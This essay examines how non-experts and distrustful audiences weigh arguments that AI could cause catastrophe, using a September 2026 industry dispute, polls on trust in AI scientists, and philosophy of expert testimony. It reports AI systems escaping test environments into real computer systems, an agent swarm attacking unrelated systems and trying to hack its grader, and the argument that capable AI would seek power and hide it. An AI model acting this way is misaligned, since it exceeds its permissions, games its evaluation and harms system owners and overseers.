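# How people who distrust experts judge arguments that AI could cause catastrophe

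## The two arguments, the doubters and the dispute of September 2026

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence warn that it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. Others with similar training think the warning is wrong. Most people who hear the dispute cannot settle it themselves. They have never trained a large AI model, cannot inspect companies' unreleased models, and may struggle to tell a bad technical argument from a good one. So they judge the warning as people judge any claim beyond their own knowledge, by asking who gains from it, whether the experts agree, whether the people giving it were right before, whether the argument holds together, and whose side it helps.

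Philosophers and psychologists have studied such tests for decades, mostly on subjects like climate change and vaccines. Few have studied how people apply them to AI. As background, this section describes the two arguments behind most of the warnings, who doubts whom, and the public dispute of September 2026, in which people on all sides used nearly every one of the tests within about a week.

### The arguments in outline

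The power-seeking argument is about what capable AI systems would try to do.

1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals over long stretches of time and that outdo people at the skills that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion and research.
2. Developers cannot set the goals of these systems exactly. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a system can come out of training with goals nobody intended.
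3. Power serves almost any goal. Whatever a system is after, it will usually get more of it with more money, more computing capacity and nobody able to switch it off.
4. Some capable systems with unintended goals would therefore try to gain power and keep it, and would hide the attempt if hiding helped.
5. At least one such attempt would succeed, on a scale that people could not undo.

This argument does not depend on AI being malicious or conscious, unlike the *Terminator* films, which many people think of first. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, mentioned the killer robots in an interview for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) and said that people relate to them.

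The rapid-gains argument is about speed.

1. AI research is work that AI systems can do, and they do a growing share of it.
2. Better systems do this work better, so each generation shortens the wait for the next.
3. The gain from each round is large enough to outweigh whatever slows research down, such as scarce chips, slow experiments and ideas that get harder to find.
4. The human ability to test, understand and govern AI does not speed up to match.
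5. AI could therefore pass from systems that people can control to systems that they cannot, too fast for anyone to notice the change and correct it.

Researchers call the loop in the first two premises recursive self-improvement, and they call an AI system far beyond human ability a superintelligence.

A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the other. The rapid-gains argument is no reason to think that a superintelligence would want anything harmful. Someone who thinks that scarce chips will keep progress gradual may still accept the power-seeking argument, which includes no date, and expect decades to prepare for such systems. Most of the urgency in the public warnings comes from accepting both arguments.

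### Who the outsiders are

Here, *outsider* means someone who lacks either the training or the access to check claims about AI directly, whatever their education or politics. A junior-high science teacher, a heart surgeon and a senator are all outsiders. David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the Trump administration's AI policy, is also an outsider by his own account. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote to the heads of two AI companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

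Many outsiders have no strong view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, even though most Americans now tell pollsters that it is developing too fast. Theusch, for example, worried mainly about his job, since he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. As for the rest, he told Fortune that he did not know "where it's going to land". Having no settled opinion of the experts is different from distrusting them, although people in either group may answer "not sure" when asked about extinction.

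The heterodox reader has reasons, good or bad, to reject official expertise. These might include a health agency that reversed its advice, a financial crisis that prominent economists did not foresee, or years of reading critics of climate science. Such a reader may know a great deal. The same news can push this reader and someone with no strong view in opposite directions. Someone with no strong view who hears that senior staff at an AI company fear human extinction has probably learned something. A heterodox reader may find the claim less believable because it comes from people they expect to be misleading. Many outsiders fall between these two, and someone can be heterodox about vaccines without having thought about AI.

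### The AI establishment

The doubters distrust a loose group of people who can be called *the AI establishment*. The group has three parts.

Academic AI researchers publish their results, and surveys show that they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. AI companies and their staff build the most capable systems and are usually the only people who have seen the newest ones. The most important companies in the events below are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. AI safety organisations and the philanthropists who fund many of them study the dangers, test models and press for rules. One of these organisations is METR, which evaluates what AI models can do and how they behave.

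People often move between these groups. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a plan, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted, under which outside evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops inside the firms they check. An outsider who complains that they are all the same people has a point about their careers but not about their opinions, because the chief executives of the largest companies contradict each other in public.

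The dispute over AI differs from those that most research on distrust has studied. Scientists warned about climate change, and much of the fossil-fuel industry resisted the warning. Vaccine manufacturers and the great majority of scientists say vaccines are safe, while dissident doctors and campaigners deny it. In both disputes, a listener can at least see where the commercial interest lies. With AI, some manufacturers warn about their own product but continue to build it, while other experts and manufacturers dispute the warning. President Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and his own answer was that the whole thing was a hoax (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

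Familiar rules of thumb fail here. Discounting whatever the industry says works reasonably well for tobacco or oil, but a listener who discounts an AI company's alarm ends up agreeing with Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown and has his own commercial interest as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Listening to the dissidents doesn't help either, because the best-known dissident of September 2026 resigned from Anthropic in protest, and four days later the company's chief executive himself called for a slowdown.

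### September 2026

In the summer before the September dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that they said so more frankly in private than in the press, and that this was not a marketing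 stunt. More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next morning.

Coxon's claim was narrower than many of the headlines. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not allege misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners in the future.

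The same interview included a fact that people who doubted his motives could use to judge them. Anthropic staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He had made a real financial sacrifice, but not a complete one, because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom). Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was making a sincere effort but so far had no plan for aligning a superintelligence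 and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The posts appear in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Hubinger's "more than 10%" became 10% in the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. The estimate was about systems that do not exist yet. Maxwell reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current systems low, but many repetitions of the figure left this out.

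On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. They correspond roughly to the two arguments above. The first was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and had tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The damage was small. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps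 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

That forecast differs from Hubinger's claim. A botnet on that scale would be a disaster, but not by itself an AI catastrophe in the sense of extinction or permanent loss of control. Amodei presented it as a stage from which the damage could grow. Much of the coverage described both claims as "doom" without distinguishing them.

Amodei proposed three measures short of a halt. He wanted companies to admit embedded outside evaluators, and he immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies and governments in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Those governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

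His rivals agreed surprisingly quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at 12:30, and at seven in the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. Altman had also told an interviewer that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027 because it had too much safety work to do. These competitors had little history of agreeing on anything, although Anthropic is a large customer of Musk's data centres.

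Critics questioned the companies' motives the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Late that night Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown was either a bid for "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to suit itself, or "an election-season psyop". The midterm elections were 51 days away. He also suggested that the companies had a motive other than altruism, because a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous liability.

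President Trump rejected a moratorium on Sunday 13 September. Speaking to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", which he did not identify. He said that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium, saying that China would overtake the United States. On Monday, in a phone call that Huang took on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, Trump said that robots were not going to take over the world and that the idea was a hoax. His phrase "sick conspiracy", reported in CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), was also repeated around the world.

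Trump made two separate points, and only one concerns whether the arguments are true. He denied the danger when he said "The robots will not take over." His other point, "China would win," is an objection to the remedy, and a person could hold it while believing everything Coxon wrote. His government had also treated some AI risk as real. In June, as Garekar notes, it blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards.

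By the middle of the week the industry had visibly split, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also against a coordinated slowdown. The press was divided too. VandeHei and Allen, who had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened, thought it reckless to ignore warnings from people who had seen the unreleased models. Others saw hypocrisy, but Stanciuc thought the companies were trapped, because everyone involved seemed to believe in the risk and nobody believed that stopping alone would help. The most pointed sceptical reply was *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on 17 September by Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making matters worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. Because the company was preparing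 to sell shares and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion, Karpf considered its chief executive a poor choice to decide how fast anyone should go.

Knowing that people distrust whoever made a proposal does little to predict what they will think should happen next. Neither Karpf nor Sacks took Amodei's proposal at face value, and both pointed to what his company stood to gain. But Karpf concluded that the industry should not police itself, while Sacks concluded that the companies should restrain themselves and stop asking the government to step in.

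Anthropic kept building AI. That November, in the sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, and he believed that careful developers could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The White House had moved some way from a flat refusal, since Amodei could now cite a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

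An outsider who followed the dispute closely would have learned a lot about the people involved but very little about whether AI will seek power or improve too fast to control. VandeHei and Allen, though alarmed, told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Part of Coxon's evidence was what colleagues had said in private, and Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate. Amodei's twelve months will not be up until September 2027, and because he spoke of what a swarm *could* do, a year without such an event would not prove him wrong. Outsiders did have some signs to go on: the shares that Coxon gave up and the ones he kept, four rivals agreeing within nine hours, Huang and Zuckerberg dissenting, and a president and Senator Bernie Sanders, who promised a bill to pause AI development, taking opposite sides. That leaves the question of which signs outsiders can use when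 they cannot check the evidence themselves.

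## What distrust of experts is, and how it relates to fear of AI

Anyone who believes a warning about AI without being able to check it is trusting the person who gave it. Psychologists who measure trust in experts usually ask about competence (whether the expert knows the subject), honesty (whether the expert will say what they know) and goodwill (whether the expert cares what happens to people like the listener). A listener can trust an expert in one of these ways but not another. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) call them expertise, integrity and benevolence, and add that trust drops when people see scientists as an elite cut off from ordinary life.

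Distrust is the expectation that a source will fall short in knowledge, honesty or goodwill. Someone could think that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic knows as much about aligning AI as anyone, and that he sincerely believes his risk estimate of "more than 10%", and still expect Anthropic to put winning ahead of strangers' safety. The kind of distrust matters because a listener who doubts a company's goodwill won't trust it more if it sends a better-qualified spokesman.

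The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that to distrust someone is to think they have a commitment and expect them not to meet it. On this view, having no opinion of someone is not distrust. Few people distrust botanists about AI, for example, because botanists have made no commitment about it. A pollster who offers only degrees of trust cannot record whether a respondent distrusts someone or has no opinion of them.

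Distrust of experts also differs from ignorance, since a person who knows nothing about machine learning may trust its experts completely, as most people trust their dentist. Sceptics don't necessarily distrust experts either. They want more evidence before believing a claim, whoever makes it, and would question Jensen Huang's assurance that the risks are overblown as closely as Dario Amodei's forecast of a botnet.

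Some people suspect secret plots behind almost any event, a tendency psychologists call conspiracy mentality. They measure it by asking whether people agree with general statements, such as that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions. *Using Power as a Negative Cue* (Imhoff, Lamberty and Klein, 2018) found that people high in conspiracy mentality gave powerful sources less credit than other people did, and powerless sources more. Such a listener holds power itself against a speaker, and so would probably believe Jacob Coxon's warning over Amodei's, since Amodei runs the company and Coxon had just left it. By contrast, someone who distrusts a source for what it has done should trust it more if it behaves better, though the two listeners may give a pollster the same answers.

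### When distrust is warranted

Distrust is warranted when a listener has good evidence that a source is incompetent on the subject, dishonest about it, or careless about the listener's interests.

In early May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. British officials said at first that there was no danger. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the area. It told farmers to expect the ban to last about three weeks, because its scientists thought caesium levels in the animals would soon fall. In July it extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had relied on what they knew of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants absorb little of it. But plants readily absorb caesium from the acid peat of the Cumbrian fells, so the sheep kept eating it. Some farms remained under restrictions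 until 2012.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist, interviewed the farmers and published his account in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Government scientists had penned sheep on the fells to test whether spreading absorbent clay on the ground would keep caesium out of the animals. Farmers objected that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in. The scientists went ahead, and later dropped the experiment without acknowledging the objection. Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination was older and came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials replied that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later conceded that about half of the caesium had come from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

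The farmers could not have measured isotopes themselves, so they judged the scientists by conduct they could see, such as giving a forecast without expressing doubt and then reversing it within weeks. Wynne complained that the experts mistook this judgement for a failure to understand science.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that the farmers were experts on hill sheep who lacked certificates, and should not be treated as lay people. If so, the case supports listening to uncredentialled experts, but does little to support listening to people with no relevant experience. This makes it hard to apply to AI, because few outsiders know AI as well as the farmers knew the fells. Ron Theusch's work as a truck driver cannot tell him how a model will behave when it is unmonitored. But he may well know how companies treat their workers when a cheaper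 machine becomes available, which is relevant to judging goodwill.

The philosopher Maya Goldenberg made a similar argument about medicine in *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021). She attributed parents' hesitancy to poor trust in the institutions behind the science, for reasons that include racism in medicine and the influence of commerce on medical research. Health officials often assume instead that these parents have misunderstood the science, reason badly or despise expertise. Goldenberg also pointed out that officials may cite how rarely a vaccine harms anyone in a whole population when a parent wants to know whether it will harm their child. A parent who keeps hearing only the population figure may decide that nobody is listening.

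Good reasons for distrust can still lead someone to a false belief. A parent with a real grievance against drug companies may refuse routine childhood vaccines, which are safe for nearly everyone, and leave a child unprotected. An outsider with good reason to distrust AI companies could similarly overestimate or underestimate the danger of AI.

### Ignorance and disinformation as the cause

Many scientists have held a simpler view, that the public rejects expert claims because it knows too little. Critics later named this view the deficit model. It was part of the reason the Royal Society's report *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985) urged scientists to explain their work to the public. The view has some support. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) pooled surveys from 40 countries and found a weak link between knowing more scientific facts and thinking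 better of science.

Others blame distrust on people who spread doubt on purpose. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces how a small group of scientists with political and industry connections cast doubt on the harms of smoking and later on global warming. *Measuring the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (Loomba and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 8,000 people in Britain and the United States. Most saw false claims about the new vaccines, and the rest saw accurate information. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false claims cut that intention by about six percentage points in each country. Unlike Wynne's interviews and Goldenberg's argument, the experiment provides evidence about cause.

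Ignorance is probably not the main cause, because correcting it often doesn't work. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan et al., 2014) reports a trial of four messages with 1,759 American parents. Material refuting the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism reduced belief in the link, but none of the four messages made parents more willing to vaccinate. The rival accounts can also both be true, since people are more likely to believe a false rumour about officials where officials have already misled them.

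Recent polls on AI fit the ignorance view poorly. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much they knew about AI, 47% answered "a great deal" or "a good amount" in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. Opinion moved more, with the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rising from 31% to nearly four in ten in a year of polling by Bentley University and Gallup, according to Semafor. Using AI does not seem to make people less worried either. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), half of all Americans said they were worried about AI, and so did 48% of those who use it every day. But people are poor judges of their own knowledge, so a defender of the ignorance view could still say that daily users understand less than they think.

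### How much distrust there is, and of whom

Most people in most countries trust scientists. For *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries* (2025), Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They scored trust from 1 to 5, combining competence, honesty, goodwill and openness to other people's views. The average was 3.62, and no country's average was low enough to count as distrust. While 78% thought scientists qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most of them honest and 56% thought them concerned about people's wellbeing. Only 42% believed that scientists pay attention to what others think. The Cumbrian farmers also complained that scientists did not listen to them.

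These respondents were thinking of scientists in general. Trust in more official sources can be much lower and can fall quickly. The share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026 (AP-NORC, 2026).

The best figures on trust in AI researchers come from an American panel that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) surveys repeatedly. Thirteen questions, grouped into five factors, measure whether respondents think scientists are credible (competent, trustworthy and sharing the respondent's values), prudent (careful not to replace old problems with new ones), unbiased, self-correcting and beneficial. A separate question measures how much people trust scientists to act in their best interest. The table shows the shares who answered favourably in November 2023 and February 2024.

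| | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 70% | 62% | 49% |
| Trustworthy | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| Share my values | 36% | 38% | 15% |
| Findings benefit people like me | 60% | 44% | 35% |
| Findings benefit the country | 66% | 50% | 41% |
| Act in the best interest of people like me | 36% | 39% | 12% |

AI scientists score lowest in every row. Their score is about 70% of that of scientists in general for competence, under half for trustworthiness and a third for acting in people's best interest. An AI researcher who answers doubters by listing qualifications is therefore addressing the smallest of these gaps.

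However, low agreement can reflect the lack of a view as well as distrust. Only 15% agreed that AI scientists share their values, but only 35% disagreed, and about half had no view either way. More people had a view on bias, with 21% agreeing that AI scientists can overcome human and political biases and 41% disagreeing. Prudence had the fewest people without a view, with 59% agreeing that AI scientists create unintended consequences and 9% disagreeing.

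Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, analysed the same panel up to 2025. AI scientists again had the worst overall rating, and the belief about unintended consequences accounted for the difference. This belief is an unusual kind of distrust, because a respondent who accepted every premise of the power-seeking argument would rate AI scientists poorly for prudence, and so would one who worried only about deepfakes. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 69.5% of Americans expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. Many people who rate AI scientists poorly may already partly agree with those who warn about AI.

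Walter and colleagues also found that political ideology and choice of news media predicted people's opinions of AI scientists much less well than their opinions of climate scientists or of scientists in general. That may change, since liberals and conservatives now differ more over the danger of AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The size of the gap depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But people could divide along party lines over the danger while still agreeing about the scientists.

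### Fear and trust in the polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% had a lot.

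"Could potentially threaten" is a low bar, and polls that use other wordings get different results. A poll for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei's essay, asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. In an October 2025 survey covered by Android Central, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". A May and June 2026 poll for The Argument, an American magazine, found that 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) adds that only 6% of those voters ranked AI among their top two issues, so an answer about extinction is a weak sign of what people will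 act on.

People also differ in what they fear about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents, which are the main subject of the catastrophe arguments. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that most Americans also worry about models acting on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune covered in October, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

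Questions about the makers of AI vary just as much, and they often measure one part of trust without naming it. In May, CBS News (2026) asked about goodwill when it asked whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power", and 78% said yes. The same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, so a large share of people must have thought they had both good and bad aims.

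In Britain, YouGov (2026) asked on 10 September whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". A person can think something is realistic but still very unlikely, so this question too sets a low bar for answering "realistic". On 25 September YouGov (2026) asked how much confidence people had in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and prevent hackers from using them to get at confidential data. This question is only about competence, since an honest and well-meaning company could still be unable to do these things. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported a week later that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants, which is closer to measuring whether people like the companies.

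Distrust of AI companies does not seem to extend to everyone who might supervise them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults who should decide how the technology develops. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies all ranked above the companies (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

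### Why distrust can raise or lower fear

Early research on trust and danger mostly looked at experts who were offering reassurance. *Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000) found that people who trusted the authorities in charge of a hazard saw less risk in it, but only when they knew little about the hazard themselves. The farmers who distrusted British officials had more reason to worry about caesium. With climate change, experts are giving the warning, so people who distrust them tend to worry less.

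AI companies both build AI and warn about its dangers, so distrust of a company can either raise or lower a listener's fear of AI. A listener who doubts a company's goodwill, and thinks it cares only for money, has reason to expect it to release a dangerous product. The same listener has reason to discount its warnings if alarm helps it to sell shares or win favourable rules. Doubts about competence can also have either effect. The power-seeking argument concerns a company that can build a very capable system but cannot control it, so doubts about the company's control make the danger more plausible, while doubts that it can build such a system make the danger less plausible. The effect of doubting a company's honesty depends on what the company has said. Hubinger put the risk from current models low and the risk from future ones high, so a listener who thought him a liar would have to raise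 the first estimate and lower the second.

Someone who dismisses a warning about AI as marketing should be as worried as they were before they heard it. Dismissing it gives them no reason to feel safer, and they may already have been worried.

The Politico poll measured this kind of suspicion directly. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% called the warnings marketing. Quinnipiac found that only about a quarter of Americans trust those leaders at all. Together, the polls suggest that at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere but distrust them anyway. This estimate is rough because the pollsters questioned different people, but the two views are consistent. Someone who believes that Amodei is frightened may trust him less because his company keeps building the technology.

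### What the polls cannot show about cause

Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and 74% distrust AI leaders, but these totals don't show how much the two groups overlap or whether the distrust causes the concern. Because the figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults must be in both groups. If the overlap is exactly 47%, then 64% of the people who distrust AI leaders are concerned, as is everyone who does not distrust them, so distrust would go with less fear. If the overlap is as large as it can be, nearly everyone who distrusts AI leaders is concerned and nobody else is. The true overlap must lie somewhere in this range, and finding it would require a breakdown of one answer by the other.

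Even that breakdown would not show whether distrust causes fear. It may, but someone who reads that a company's AI agents broke into other people's computers may become afraid first and distrust the company as a result. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may develop both attitudes without either causing the other. A cross-sectional poll, which questions each person once, would give the same results in all three cases.

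Comparing different organizations' polls over time is also risky. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% held that view in February 2026, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. The similar figures suggest that opinion did not change after agents escaped from two companies' test environments and the September dispute broke out, but the polls treated undecided people differently. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's answer options left almost no room for the undecided. Among people who chose a speed, the share saying "too fast" fell from 75% to 65%. A month of warnings about extinction is unlikely to have reassured the public. More likely, people who would have told Pew they were unsure told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. Quinnipiac provides better evidence because it repeated its own question.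 In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

In the spring of 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read short news items about advances in AI or about other scientific advances. Both groups read about language, medicine and dating. People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating, and for language the researchers attributed it mainly to fear. Because the items were randomly assigned, what people read caused the difference in trust. The role of fear is less certain, since the researchers measured fear but did not randomly assign it. The items also described different discoveries, so some of the gap may reflect the particular stories rather than AI itself. The experiment tested how news affects trust in a technology. Testing whether distrust of AI companies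 makes people fear a catastrophe would require changing how much people trust the companies and then asking them about the danger.

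## How a non-specialist can choose between disagreeing experts

A listener who distrusts everyone in a dispute still has to decide who is most likely to be right. Two weeks after Coxon resigned, the Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (22 September 2026) that media coverage had left people short of answers. The general problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers returned to it in the 1980s, and some think an outsider can do better than guessing.

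### Why everyone has to rely on someone

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine investigating any one of them, but not all. He argued that such beliefs are still rational if the believer has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for them. For example, someone who has never read a study of tobacco can have good reason to think that cancer researchers have done the research.

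Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. AI researchers usually rely on other experts too when they discuss engineered viruses or chip supply.

Hardwig concluded that a rational layman will usually defer to the experts. He allowed exceptions for experts who are biased, lying or covering for their peers. He also noticed that these suspicions matter more to a layman than to a colleague, who can test a biased expert's argument instead of relying on the expert's word. An outsider who asks who profits from a warning about AI may therefore be asking a relevant question.

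Hardwig thought that if a layman cannot find out which of the disagreeing experts are best, or if the best are divided, he must suspend belief or settle the matter on "some admittedly nonrational basis".

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) thought this too pessimistic. He imagined a novice, someone who has no opinions on a subject or doesn't trust the ones they have, listening to two experts who contradict each other. He identified five kinds of evidence that could give the novice reason to prefer one expert.

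**The experts' arguments.** Much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. This makes it hard for a novice to judge a conclusion by checking the premises and whether they support it. But a novice may notice that one expert answers all the other's evidence, while the other never answers hers. Goldman thought this could be a sign that the first expert knows more, even to a listener who cannot judge whether her answers are correct. He warned against giving much weight to speed and fluency, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

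**Agreement by other experts.** A second expert's agreement is worth something only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman showed this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If X and Y stand for two experts believing a claim H, the ratio for both opinions together is

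P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

Suppose that expert X would believe a claim with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. X's belief is then four times as likely if the claim is true, which would raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 10% to about 31%. If a second expert, Y, is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, the combined ratio is 16 and confidence rises to 64%. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence and confidence stays at 31%, however many more followers X has. In an intermediate case, where Y reads X's reasons, always agrees when X is right and catches half of X's mistakes, the combined ratio is 8 and confidence rises to 47%.

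A small group of experts who think independently can therefore outweigh a larger group who follow a leader. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not always true and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for doubt is that followers may have chosen their leader well. If they would have abandoned a less reliable one, their loyalty is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

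Degrees, professional posts and colleagues' opinions are all appraisals by other experts. Goldman treated them as another form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic claims that the institution considers sound. Learning that one part of the AI establishment respects another will therefore do little to help an outsider who distrusts all of it.

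**Interests and biases.** Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests can distort an expert's opinion without making the expert lie. Goldman was more worried about a bias that an entire field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to win funding, because asking a second expert from that field will not expose it.

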